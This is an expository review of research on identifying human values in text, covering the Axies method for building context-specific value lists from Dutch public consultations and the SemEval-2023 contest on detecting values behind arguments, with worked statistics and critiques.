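Someone has to read the reasons people give in a consultation and work out which values they reflect. The Dutch consultation on Covid-19 measures produced 59,461 usable comments, far more than one person can read carefully. In *Axies*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) therefore use software to select the opinions worth reading and have people decide which values those opinions express.

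A small group of annotators applies Axies in two phases. During exploration, each annotator works alone, reading opinions and building a list of values, which the opinions' writers need not have named. During consolidation, the group merges its members' lists. Each entry on the finished list has a name, some keywords that tie the value to the context, and a defining goal, a sentence about what it means to hold that value in that context.

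### Choosing what people read

Most comments in a consultation repeat a few common reasons, so annotators reading a random selection would spend much of their time on repeats. Axies instead shows them opinions that differ from what they have already read. To compare opinions, it uses Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles, which suggests unrelated content.

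A value also gets a vector, so that the software can compare it with opinions. If M stands for the vector that Sentence-BERT produces, n for the value's name and k₁ to kₘ for its keywords, then

M(v) = (M(n) + M(k₁) + … + M(kₘ)) ÷ ‖M(n) + M(k₁) + … + M(kₘ)‖

The double bars stand for the length of the summed vector, and dividing by it gives every value a vector of length 1. Suppose vectors had two numbers instead of 768, the name "landscape preservation" had the vector (1, 0), and the value's only keyword, "view", had (0.6, 0.8). The sum would be (1.6, 0.8), with a length of about 1.79, so the value's vector would be about (0.89, 0.45).

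The software then picks opinions by farthest-first traversal:

1. For each unread opinion, it stores the distance to the nearest thing already covered. That may be an opinion that anyone in the group has read or a value that this annotator has noted.
2. It shows the annotator the opinion for which this distance is largest.
3. The annotator adds a value, changes an existing one or moves on.
4. The software updates each stored distance. The new figure is the smallest of the old distance, the distance to the opinion just read, and the distances to any values just added.

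The first choice is random because nothing has been covered yet. For a later step, suppose an annotator for the imagined town has just read "Turbines would ruin the view from the ridge" and added landscape preservation as a value, with four opinions remaining.

| Unread opinion | Stored distance | To the opinion just read | To the new value | Updated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leave the hills as they are" | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
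| "We shouldn't depend on foreign gas" | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| "My mother can't afford her heating" | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| "Protect the birds on the lake" | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The comment about heating comes next because it has the largest updated distance, 0.75. If the annotator had added no value, the comment about birds would have come next, with 0.78. Adding landscape preservation brought that comment closer to the material already covered, so the software ranked it lower. The group's members share a record of which opinions have been read, so they also see different parts of the collection.

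The method is good at finding rare concerns, but an opinion can also be far from the others because it is garbled, sarcastic or off topic. Annotators must skip such comments. They also cannot judge how common a value is from the comments they have read. The vectors may also reflect wording more than motives. Two residents may both write that they want no turbines on the ridge, one because of the view and the other because of house prices. Once an annotator has read the first comment, the software will hold back the second.

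When an annotator names a value, the software suggests five similar words as keywords. Annotators can also ask for the unread opinions closest to a value to help them sharpen it. They decide when to stop, but are advised to continue until several new opinions in a row have not changed their list. Qualitative researchers call this point saturation. To help annotators recognise it, a chart shows a bar for each opinion they have read, coloured by what they did with it.

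### Merging the individual lists

One group in the experiments began consolidation with 35 values, which make 595 possible pairs. So that people do not have to compare every pair, the software shows the two values whose vectors are closest, since these are the most likely to be duplicates. The annotators who proposed these values explain what they meant and can look up the opinions that prompted them. The group can then merge the two values, reword one or both to make the difference clearer, or leave them alone, in which case the software does not show that pair again.

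When the group thinks the list is good enough, it checks each value against five of Schwartz's six features of values. It leaves out the remaining feature, that values apply across situations, because Axies looks for values that belong to one context. The annotators then write the defining goals of the values. For energy independence, one group chose keywords such as "own backyard" and "storage", and defined the goal as having an energy source that does not rely on external providers.

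The automatic pairing did not work especially well. *A Collaborative Platform for Identifying Context-Specific Values* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) reports that annotators often looked at a suggested pair and did nothing, and sometimes chose pairs by hand. The paper suggests limiting the influence of keywords on a value's vector. This might help with entries like the one for control in a finished Covid-19 list, which has more than 20 keywords, including "difficult", "sly" and "app", so the word "control" itself contributes little to the vector.

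### The lists that two groups made

For the first experiment, six researchers who already worked on values formed two groups of three. Each group had two computer scientists and one member with a background in technology and policy-making. Both groups applied Axies to the 59,461 Covid-19 opinions and to 3,221 opinions from the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. Some of the six did not read Dutch fluently, so everyone worked from machine translations.

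| Topic | Group | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 1 | Autonomy, being social, care, control, economic prosperity, enjoyment, fairness, feasibility, nuclear family, safety, well-being |
| Covid-19 | 2 | Acceptance of misbehaviour, autonomy, belonging to a group, conformity, economic security, equality, mental health, pleasure, safety and health |
| Energy | 1 | Community, distributional justice, distrust, effectiveness, energy independence, equal opportunities, guidance, innovation, landscape preservation, planning for rainy days, regional benefits, representation, support, sustainability |
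| Energy | 2 | Community, fairness, free market economy, freedom, inevitability, initiative, involvement, local benefit, nature and landscape, organizational leadership, support, technical reliability, technological innovation |

Exploration took each person a little over an hour per topic on average, and each consolidation took between 105 and 120 minutes. Each list therefore took the three members about nine person-hours in total, more than 60% of it in consolidation. Annotators differed widely in how finely they divided the material. In group 2, one person stopped after 50 minutes with 6 energy values, while another had 19 after an hour.

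The full lists in Liscio (2024), *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, include concerns that a designer could easily have missed, such as a reliable supply in a severe winter. But some entries are hard to accept as values. Group 2 defined inevitability as the realization that people must act whatever they prefer, and free market economy as the belief that such an economy brings the best gains for all. These are beliefs about the world, and an agent cannot promote them in the way it could promote a reliable supply. One keyword for distrust, "delivered to the gods", looks like a literal translation of a Dutch expression for being at the mercy of fate.

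### Are the values specific to their context?

In the second experiment, two graduate students with a background in technology and policy-making rated all 57 values, the 47 from Axies and Schwartz's ten, in random order. Liscio and colleagues call these raters policy experts. For each value, they said on a scale from 1 to 5 whether knowing citizens' preferences about it would help them make policy. They did this once for Covid-19 and once for energy, then discussed the two values they disagreed on most. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on graded scales, rose from 0.68 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement.

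Liscio and colleagues used a Kruskal–Wallis test to check whether the lists' ratings differed, then tested each pair of lists with a correction for multiple comparisons. They measured the size of each difference with Cliff's delta, which pairs every value in one list with every value in the other. Delta is the share of pairs in which the first list's value has the higher rating minus the share in which it has the lower one.

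The energy values did far better than Schwartz's for energy policy (delta 0.92, p = 0.001). The Covid-19 values also did better than Schwartz's for Covid-19 policy, but by a smaller margin (delta 0.66, p = 0.04). Liscio and colleagues think the margin was smaller because the pandemic affected so many parts of life that general values were more informative. Each Axies list also did better in its own context than the list for the other topic.

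These tests count each value as a separate observation, but all the ratings come from two people. A third rater with a different view of policy could change the result, and the p-values do not reflect this. The two raters had also judged the Axies values for the 2021 paper, so they may have recognised that Schwartz's ten were new.

Ratings of single values were less stable than the comparison between lists. In the 2021 experiment, care and representation scored below 3 for their own contexts. In the 2022 experiment, representation, control, technological innovation and equal opportunities scored below 3. Control scored below 3 for Covid-19, the topic it came from, but above 3 for energy. A designer can reasonably conclude that a list made for a context suits that context better than Schwartz's list, but one low rating is not enough reason to drop a value.

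### Can other people understand and use them?

The third experiment used paid workers from the online platform Prolific. Of the 115 who finished, Liscio and colleagues kept the 72 who met standards set before the analysis, such as recognizing that a value is not distinct from itself. Each worker received one list of values, rated how clear each value was and how easily they could tell pairs of values apart, and labeled opinions with the values each one expressed.

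The workers found most Axies values clear. Of the 47, 38 had an average rating of at least 4 out of 5, and only distrust fell below 3. The difference in clarity between the Covid-19 values and Schwartz's was not significant (p = 0.13), but workers found the energy values less clear than Schwartz's (delta −0.74, p = 0.001). Liscio and colleagues suggest that this is because energy policy uses specialised ideas, whereas everyone was living through the pandemic, and because Schwartz's wording has been refined over years.

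The clarity ratings for energy are evidence against their conjecture that laypeople would find it easier to choose between context-specific values than between general ones. This evidence is inconclusive because no worker had to choose between two values, and a person may understand the word "security" without knowing what it implies for a wind turbine.

Workers could tell most values apart. The average rating fell below 3 for 14.3% of the Covid-19 pairs, 22.5% of the energy pairs and 11.1% of Schwartz's pairs, and no difference between any two lists was significant after correction. The ratings for Schwartz's pairs matched his theory. Conformity and tradition, neighbours on the circle, scored 1.67, while self-direction and conformity, on opposite sides, scored 5.

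For the labelling task, three workers per list labelled each of 100 opinions from each consultation. Liscio and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two annotators. The averages below come from the kappas they report for each value.

| List | Number of values | Value labels on 100 opinions | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, group 1 | 11 | 238 | 0.13 |
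| Covid-19, group 2 | 9 | 172 | 0.25 |
| Covid-19, Schwartz | 10 | 113 | 0.06 |
| Energy, group 1 | 14 | 149 | 0.16 |
| Energy, group 2 | 13 | 183 | 0.23 |
| Energy, Schwartz | 10 | 90 | 0.10 |

For both topics, workers found more Axies values than Schwartz values in the same opinions (p < 0.001, Wilcoxon's rank-sum test). The energy lists are longer than Schwartz's, which could explain part of the gap for that topic, but the second Covid-19 list has only nine values, so length cannot explain the gap there. Average agreement was also higher with the Axies lists (p = 0.02 for Covid-19 and 0.03 for energy, Welch's t-test).

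Agreement was higher but still low. Of the 47 Axies values, 26 fell in the range that Liscio and colleagues label poor. The two values with the highest agreement, economic security and landscape preservation, reached 0.63, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for even tentative conclusions. Liscio and colleagues argue that values are inherently hard to label, that the workers had no training, and that some values came up too rarely to estimate agreement well.

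Workers may also have been recognising what an opinion was about more than the value behind it. Agreement was highest for values with an obvious subject, such as the economy, the landscape and mental health. It was much lower for autonomy (−0.07 in one list and 0.01 in the other), equality (0.08) and care (0.10), which are close to general values. If so, context-specific values have an advantage partly because they resemble topics, which would make them easier to label but would not show that the labels capture people's reasons.

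### Does it matter who applies the method?

Liscio and colleagues claim that the values Axies produces don't depend on who applies it. Liscio, Jonker and Murukannaiah repeat this as a conclusion in *Identifying Context-Specific Values via Hybrid Intelligence*. If this is true, a council can use one group's list without worrying that another group would have produced a different one.

The evidence comes from the 100 labelled opinions per topic. An opinion counted as expressing a value if at least two of the three workers who labelled it chose that value. Liscio and colleagues then paired values from the two groups' lists and calculated each pair's Jaccard similarity, which is the number of opinions expressing both values divided by the number expressing at least one. If workers attached economic prosperity to 20 opinions and economic security to 25, with 15 in common, the similarity would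 be 15 ÷ 30, or 0.50. Every value had a similarity above zero with at least one value on the other group's list.

One shared opinion is enough to meet that standard. If workers had assigned each value to 10 of the 100 opinions at random, any two values would still share an opinion about two times in three, and a value would almost certainly share an opinion with at least one value on a list of 13. Schwartz's values also met the standard in 39 of 40 comparisons with an Axies list, yet Liscio and colleagues describe the relation between the two kinds of list as weak overall.

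They also point to matches in meaning, which are better evidence. Planning for rainy days in one energy list and technical reliability in the other both concern unforeseen circumstances, and group 2's fairness covers what group 1 divided into equal opportunities and regional benefits. But values with similar names can differ in ways that matter to an agent. Group 1 defined economic prosperity as being able to afford what one needs, while group 2 defined economic security as limiting the economic damage from the pandemic and the measures against it. An agent could measure the first from household budgets, while the second might lead it to support businesses.

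Energy independence, a standard example of a context-specific value, appears by name in only one of the two energy lists. Group 2 put regulating one's own energy among its keywords for initiative, and independence among those for freedom. A council that used group 2's list could not ask residents how they rank energy independence against the landscape. Average agreement (kappa) also differs between the lists. It is almost twice as high for the second Covid-19 list as for the first, although the comparison is weak because there are so few values and workers.

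Liscio and colleagues reply that they never expected identical lists, since the task requires judgement, and that discussion during consolidation reduces the effect of personal interpretations. They acknowledge that they did not test consistency statistically and that the finding needs better experiments. Researchers could run such a test without new data by shuffling the labels from one list among the 100 opinions thousands of times and measuring how much overlap arises by chance. Until someone does this, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that two similar groups noticed many of the same concerns.

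The groups were similar. All six annotators were highly educated, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35 years old. The policy raters had the same profile. Liscio and colleagues write that annotators need not be design experts, but everyone who made a list was a researcher familiar with values. The team leaves the effects of age, education and country to later studies. Liscio adds that the task is so subjective that even the same annotators might not reproduce their results.

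*A Hybrid Intelligence Method for Argument Mining* (2024) describes HyEnA, a related method that helps people extract the main arguments from a collection of opinions. Software again guides individual annotators through the opinions, but a new group then combines their results into clusters, and an automated step selects one argument to represent each cluster. If a value list were made this way, the second group would have to rely on what the first group wrote down, which would expose vague entries. However, the people who remember why they noted a value would not be there to explain it.

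### What does the software add?

The experiments compare the lists produced with Axies to Schwartz's list, but not to lists produced by the same procedure without the software. Liscio and colleagues named that comparison as future work in 2021 and again in 2022. The lists may be good because three thoughtful people read opinions for an hour and then talked for two. In that case, a random selection of opinions might have worked as well.

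The missing comparison would take roughly 90 hours of work. Five groups could use farthest-first traversal and five could read random opinions, at about nine hours of work per list. Judges who did not know which groups had used the software could then count the distinct concerns in each list. The software should help most with rare concerns, so the comparison should include some. Researchers could add a few invented comments about, say, noise at night, and check which lists include that concern.

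Nobody tested whether the values in the Axies lists predict behaviour, which is a more demanding test than clarity or labelling. If residents' rankings of energy independence and landscape preservation predicted how they divided their points in the consultation, a designer would have much better grounds for using those two values. Ryan Boyd and colleagues found in 2015 that values learned from what people write freely, for example in Facebook status messages, predict real-world behaviour better than values from questionnaires do. Steven Wilson and colleagues built on that work in 2018 with an algorithm that uses the judgements of many online workers to arrange values in a hierarchy. Both projects looked for general values, so Liscio and colleagues did not treat them as rivals to Axies.

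### Lists that language models propose

Sentence-BERT measures only how similar two texts are. Newer language models can process every comment and propose values, so there is less need to limit how many comments are read. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) describes a common bottom-up approach in which software groups texts by vector similarity and researchers then label each group. In Axies, a person names a value while reading an opinion. Labelling groups afterwards is faster, but opinions with similar wording and different motives can end up under one label. *Growth First, Care Second?* also notes warnings that bottom-up methods can reproduce cultural and social biases from a model's training data, and that their results need checks for validity and stability.

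The largest of these lists comes from conversations between people and Claude. *Values in the Wild* (2025) identified 3,307 distinct values on Claude's side of the conversations and 2,483 on the human side. It grouped Claude's values into 266 clusters, those clusters into 26 larger ones, and those into five broad domains: personal, protective, practical, social and epistemic (concerned with knowledge).

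Encouragingly, all the values in the established lists by Schwartz and the psychologist Milton Rokeach seem to have an equivalent in the new taxonomy, so little from those lists is missing. The taxonomy also includes values that few human-centred lists contain, such as logical coherence. The comparison is weaker evidence that these additions are right, because a list of 3,307 entries will contain a near match for almost any value.

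The source of the text shapes the result, as it did for Axies. Practical and epistemic values dominate, which *Values in the Wild* links to Claude's frequent use for cognitive tasks. The method included the model's implicit values but counted human values only when people stated them. In a consultation, that rule would miss many of the values that Axies annotators infer from a complaint or a story. A designer would still have to choose a level of the hierarchy, since residents cannot rank 3,307 values and the five domains are as abstract as the values in Schwartz's theory.

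*Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026) tested models more directly against people, but with a fixed list of values. Experts and several language models read ethnographic interviews, which record how people live and think in their own setting, and picked the three most important Schwartz values in each. The models came close to the human ceiling when the score depended only on which three values they chose, but did worse when the order counted. If an expert ranks security, benevolence and tradition in that order and a model reverses it, the two sets match, but the model has ranked the person's most important value last.

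The models also assigned security more often than the experts did. Their answers depended on how the researchers worded the prompt and divided the interviews, and often varied more between set-ups than the experts' answers varied between people. Qwen, a model from Alibaba, came closest to the experts and was relatively stable. Choosing from ten given values is easier to check than inventing a list, so a designer should expect at least as much variation when a model also has to name the values. In the energy case, a model that assigns security too often could give that same label to a complaint about high bills, a wish for local control and a fear of power cuts.

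Running the model several times with different prompts would reveal unstable entries, but not a bias that all the runs share. People would still need to read some of the original comments, especially those that fit none of the proposed values. *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation*, which examines whether language models can find values and conflicts between them in transcripts of public discussions, starts from the premise that such models avoid obscuring minority opinions. A council should test that premise on its own material, and could reuse the invented comments about noise at night to do so. If ten residents out of 3,000 mention noise and the model files their comments under landscape, the list has lost the kind of concern that farthest-first traversal is meant to find.

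## Detecting the values behind short arguments

Once a town has a list of values, someone must identify which values each comment draws on. In the Axies experiments, paid workers did this by hand for 100 opinions per topic. Value detection research uses software for this labelling. Much of it works with short arguments and a fixed list of general values, because a large collection of short arguments labelled with such values exists.

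Each argument in the collection has a conclusion (the proposal under discussion), a stance (whether the speaker is for or against it) and a premise (the speaker's reason). For each of 20 value categories, the program predicts whether the argument draws on that category, so an argument can be assigned several categories or none. A Participatory Value Evaluation has much the same parts, since the policy option can serve as the conclusion, the participant's choice as the stance and the written motivation as the premise.

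*Adam-Smith at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Schroter, Dementieva and Groh, 2023) gives an example from the collection, an argument against the conclusion "We should ban whaling" with the premise that whaling is part of many cultures. Its labels are tradition and interpersonal conformity. Tradition is easy to see in the premise. Interpersonal conformity covers avoiding upsetting others and honouring one's elders, so the annotators may have thought that a ban would offend people for whom whaling is a custom. Another reader might have chosen tolerance of people who are different. The main difficulty of the task is that premises, like this one, often don't state a value.

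### Fifty-four values and 9,324 arguments

The list comes from *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* by Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022). They started with Schwartz's refined theory and added nine values, including having privacy and being courageous, after comparing it with three other value surveys and a sample of real arguments. They grouped the resulting 54 values into Schwartz's 19 narrower values, which they call categories, and a new category, universalism: objectivity, which covers being logical and having an objective view. Personal security, for example, contains having a sense of belonging, good health, no debts and a comfortable life, and being neat and tidy. Annotators suggested 48 further values, but the list already covered most of them.

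To label an argument, crowd workers imagined someone making it and then being asked why that was good. For each of the 54 values, they decided whether the person might answer with that value, for instance "Because it is good to be creative." Workers spent an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds on each argument, or about three seconds per value. Three workers labelled each argument, and their answers were merged by MACE, an algorithm that estimates how trustworthy each worker is. An argument labelled with a value was also labelled with that value's category.

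The first dataset, Webis-ArgValues-22, had 5,270 arguments, 5,020 of them from the United States. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2024) kept 4,569 of the original arguments and added 4,755 from old and new sources, for a total of 9,324.

| Source | Kind of text | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs | Crowd workers' arguments on controversial topics | 7,368 |
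| Conference on the Future of Europe | Comments on citizens' proposals | 1,098 |
| Group Discussion Ideas | Pros and cons of topics in Indian news | 399 |
| Nahj al-Balagha | Islamic religious text | 279 |
| Zhihu | Chinese question-and-answer site | 100 |
| *The New York Times* | Articles on Covid-19 | 80 |

The first three sources in the table form the main dataset of 8,865 arguments. The other three test how well a program handles unfamiliar material. Researchers extracted many of these arguments by hand and often reworded or translated them, so they are tidier than the comments a council would receive.

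The annotators did not agree closely. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.49 over the 54 values for the 2022 dataset and 0.41 for the arguments added later, both well below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the difficulty of judging 54 values at once. They also warn that their annotators, who were all in the United States, may misread texts from other cultures.

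Fang, Fang and Nguyen (2023), in *Epicurus at SemEval-2023 Task 4*, tested whether fewer, broader categories are easier to judge. Two of them labelled 100 of the arguments with the 20 categories, and their alpha was only 0.31. They point out that some categories overlap. Having wealth belongs to power over resources, while having no debts and a comfortable life belong to personal security. A resident's argument that turbines would bring in money for the village could reasonably receive either label. The test was small, but it gives no reason to think that the broader labels are more reliable.

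### How a classifier assigns the labels

Most detectors are built on a transformer, a neural network that represents each word of a text using the other words as context. A widely used one is BERT, which Google released in 2018 after training it to fill in missing words in a large body of text. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are improved versions. These models already capture a good deal about how English works, so researchers only need to adapt them to the task, a step called fine-tuning. Schroter and colleagues fine-tune their models as follows.

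1. They join the premise, stance and conclusion into one string, such as "whaling is part of a great number of cultures against We should ban whaling".
2. The transformer converts the string into a vector that represents the whole argument.
3. One further layer turns that vector into 20 raw scores, one per category.
4. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), converts each raw score z into a number between 0 and 1.
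5. The program assigns every category whose number is above a threshold.

A raw score of 1.45 for tradition, for instance, becomes 0.81. The 20 numbers don't have to add up to 1, so tradition and conformity can both score high.

During training, a loss function measures how far these numbers are from the human labels. Tasks of this kind usually use binary cross-entropy. For one category with score p, the loss is −ln(p) if the annotators assigned the category and −ln(1 − p) if they did not. Suppose the whaling argument gets 0.81 for tradition, 0.29 for interpersonal conformity and 0.22 for tolerance. The annotators assigned the first two, which contribute losses of 0.21 and 1.24, but not tolerance, which contributes 0.25. The training procedure averages the losses and changes the network's weights slightly to reduce them. The low score for conformity has the largest loss, so it influences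 this change the most. The procedure then repeats over thousands of arguments.

The threshold matters as much as the scores. At 0.5, the program would label the whaling argument with tradition alone. At 0.26 it would find both correct labels, and at 0.20 it would wrongly add tolerance. A threshold of 0.5 may look natural, but the F1-score favours a lower one. For a single category,

F1 = 2 × correct marks ÷ (all marks + all true labels)

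On average, one more mark with a probability p of being correct adds 2p to the top of this fraction and 1 to the bottom. It therefore raises the F1-score when p is greater than half the current F1-score. For a program with an F1-score of 0.56, the best threshold is about 0.28, if its scores are accurate probabilities. If a council's staff will read every comment marked as mentioning a safety problem, a missed comment is worse than a false alarm, so the threshold should be lower still.

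### The 2023 contest

In 2023, 39 teams competed on this dataset in ValueEval'23, a shared task (a contest that scores every system on the same hidden test data). *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules and results. The main test set had 1,576 arguments, and none of their conclusions appeared in the training data, so a program could not succeed by memorizing which values went with which proposal.

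The winning team, Adam Smith (Schroter and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich), averaged the scores of 12 models. They trained one model for each combination of two base models (DeBERTa and a RoBERTa given extra training on text from the main source of arguments), two rules for when to stop training (at the lowest loss or at the highest F1-score), and three splits of the training data. To choose the threshold, they set aside 300 arguments that no model had seen, tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and kept 0.26, which gave the highest F1-score.

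The 12 models were unnecessary. When Schroter and colleagues tested smaller versions after the contest, three DeBERTa models scored 0.57, slightly more than the full ensemble's 0.56, and a single model scored 0.55. The team had chosen the full ensemble because it did best on their own 500 test arguments, but it led the three-model version there by only 0.01, and differences that small between entries mean little.

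John Arthur, which came second, fine-tuned a single, larger DeBERTa. The team represented each stance, "in favour" or "against", with its own symbol, which helped slightly, and used a threshold of 0.20. Kiesel and colleagues report that adding the 100 Zhihu arguments to more than 5,000 training arguments raised the team's score from 0.53 to 0.55. They take this as a sign that more labelled data would help, although the gain from such a small addition could be due to chance.

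Hitachi turned the task into question answering. For each argument, the team put one yes-or-no question per category to BART and T5, two transformers that generate text, and also tried GPT-3 without any training on the task. The team's best run scored 0.51, but it tried other approaches too, so the score does not show how well question answering works. The approach matters for context-specific values because a system that reads questions can at least be asked about a new value, such as energy independence. A classifier with 20 fixed outputs would first need a new output and labeled examples for that value.

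Fang and colleagues used a related method under the code name Epicurus. They paired each premise with statements that defined a category, such as the annotators' instructions, and trained BERT to predict whether the premise implied the statement. They then averaged the predictions for each category. This method scored 0.46, compared with 0.42 for the organisers' BERT, which was not given definitions. A version with only two statements per category scored 0.47 and needed about 90% less computing than the full set.

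| System | Main test set | Nahj al-Balagha | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Smith, winning entry | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Adam Smith, variant with a separate rule per category | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Adam Smith, one DeBERTa, tested afterwards | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| John Arthur | 0.55 | – | – |
| Hitachi, best run on each set | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| BERT baseline | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
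| Every category assigned to every argument | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

To calculate these scores, the contest organisers averaged precision and recall over the 20 categories and took the harmonic mean of the two averages, instead of averaging the 20 F1-scores as is usual. Fang and colleagues recalculated the results in the usual way, which gave 0.55 for the winner and 0.39 for BERT. On the religious texts, three of their four models beat BERT under the usual calculation, but none did under the official one.

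The official method does make the last row of the table easy to interpret. A program that assigns every category to every argument has a recall of 1, and its precision for a category equals the share of arguments that have that label. If the average share is p, then

F1 = 2 × p × 1 ÷ (p + 1) = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

Setting this to 0.26 gives p = 0.26 ÷ (2 − 0.26), or 0.15. The average category therefore applies to about 15% of the test arguments, and the average argument has about three of the 20 labels. A score of 0.26 takes no skill, so the winner's 0.56 should be compared with 0.26, not zero.

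The winner had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.62, compared with 0.59 and 0.33 for BERT. A larger share of the winner's labels were wrong, but it found nearly twice as many of the correct ones. Its low threshold may explain part of that difference.

Kiesel and colleagues took the best run from each of the top five teams and found that a vote among them was no better than the best single run. Together, the five runs found 74% of the labels, counting any label that at least one run assigned, so all five missed about a quarter. All five agreed on 44%.

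### Which values the programs could find

An average over 20 categories hides large differences between them. The formula for p also works for a single category, so each category's score for labelling everything shows roughly how common that category was in the main test set.

| Category | Share of test arguments | F1, labelling everything | F1, BERT | F1, best of any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism: nature | 9% | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
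| Security: personal | 34% | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Universalism: concern | 37% | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 4% | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Universalism: objectivity | 30% | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Universalism: tolerance | 12% | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Face | 6% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Humility | 5% | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Stimulation | 5% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Hedonism | 2% | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

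No run scored above 0.39 for stimulation, hedonism, face or humility. Even the top scores in these categories overstate typical performance, because each is the best of many runs. The winning entry scored 0.25 for hedonism. Only about two dozen test arguments had that label, so a few changed answers would move the score noticeably.

Schroter and colleagues found that their system tended to do worse on categories with fewer training examples, but rarity can't be the whole explanation. Programs detected nature best of all, although it is much less common than personal security, and one run reached 0.69 for interpersonal conformity, which is rarer than stimulation. Nature may be easy to detect because people who care about it mention species, forests or pollution, whereas a concern for reputation can appear in an argument about almost anything.

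The test set may also make scores for particular categories misleadingly high or low, because about 80% of its arguments concern just ten conclusions. If one of those were about an environmental question, it could supply most of the examples in the nature category, and the score of 0.87 would mainly show that programs can handle that one debate.

Programs did poorly at detecting objectivity, the category that Kiesel and colleagues added to Schwartz's list. It applied to about 30% of the test arguments, so programs should have had plenty of examples to learn from. Yet BERT scored 0.33, below the 0.46 for assigning the label to every argument. For 26 of the 39 teams, the best overall run also scored below 0.46 on objectivity. Kiesel and colleagues note that Schwartz had left truth-seeking out of his theory because it correlated with values all around the circle, and they suggest that this may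 be connected to the poor results.

Another, simpler cause may be that objectivity was rarer in the material the programs learned from than in the test set. In the whole dataset, 11.5% of arguments have the value of being logical and 13.3% that of having an objective view. Even if no argument had both, the category would apply to less than 25% of the dataset, compared with 30% of the test set. This difference could have led the programs to assign the category too seldom, and it would also have raised the score for labelling everything. It may partly explain the anomaly, but not why this category was so much harder than others that are just as common.

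For the town's energy agent, a correct label may still be too broad, as in the example of the polluting factory. "Universalism: nature" includes both "protecting the environment" and "having a world of beauty", so it could apply both to a resident who wants turbines because they reduce pollution and to one who opposes them because they spoil the ridge. The 54 narrower values separate these two reasons, but programs detect them less well. BERT scored 0.26 on them in tests by Mirzakhmedova and colleagues, and "having a world of beauty" applies to only 1% of the arguments in the dataset.

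### Unfamiliar sources

The programs did worse on the religious texts and the newspaper, where the best scores were 0.40 and 0.34, from two different systems. The winning entry fell from 0.56 to 0.34 and 0.25, respectively. Some of the drop comes from the way F1-scores work. Arguments in these two sets have fewer labels, so false alarms make up a larger share of the labels a program assigns, even if it is just as good at telling arguments apart. The score for assigning every label to every argument also fell by about half.

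Precision and recall show what went wrong more clearly. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report both for the winning ensemble.

| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Nahj al-Balagha | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| *New York Times* | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The ensemble found about the same share of the correct labels in every set of texts, but it assigned far too many labels to the unfamiliar ones. The team had chosen the threshold of 0.26 using arguments with about three labels each, whereas the religious texts have between one and two. The variant that scored 0.40 on those texts replaced the shared threshold with a separate statistical rule for each category. A council could adjust the thresholds in a similar way by labelling a few hundred of its own comments, which is much less work than training a new detector.

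The newspaper results are too fragile to support a ranking. The set has only 80 arguments, and three categories do not occur in it. Interpersonal conformity seems to occur in only one argument. Hitachi labelled it correctly and got a perfect score for the category, while Adam Smith's entries got zero. Because the average covers 17 categories, that argument added about 0.06 to Hitachi's average. If Hitachi had missed it, its average would have been about 0.28 instead of 0.34, almost the same as Adam Smith's 0.27.

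### Newer language models on the same arguments

The leading systems of 2023 all needed thousands of labelled arguments, but large language models can attempt the task from a written instruction alone. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7B, an open model released by Meta in 2023. For each category, they gave the model a description, the argument and a yes-or-no question, and used the majority answer over five runs as the label.

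Without training on the task, the model scored 0.19 on the main test set, less than it would have scored by assigning every value to every argument. Its precision was 0.16, barely above the 0.15 expected from random labelling. After fine-tuning on the training arguments, the model scored 0.53, close to the winning ensemble's 0.56. On the religious texts and the newspaper it scored 0.35 and 0.28, slightly above the ensemble's 0.34 and 0.25. On the 54 narrower values it scored 0.38, well above BERT's 0.26.

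Senthilkumar, Homayounirad and Siebert (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify the Values Behind Arguments*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo with three kinds of prompt. The first gave only the instruction and the list of values. The second added at least 20 labelled examples. The third also included a justification for each label in the examples, which the model itself had written beforehand. Senthilkumar and colleagues hoped these justifications would encourage the model to reason the same way about a new argument.

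They used the older 2022 dataset, with 503 American test arguments on seven conclusions, so their scores cannot be compared with the contest scores.

| Method, on the 2022 test arguments | Precision | Recall | F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, instruction only | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, with examples | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, with examples and justifications | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
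| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Every category assigned | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

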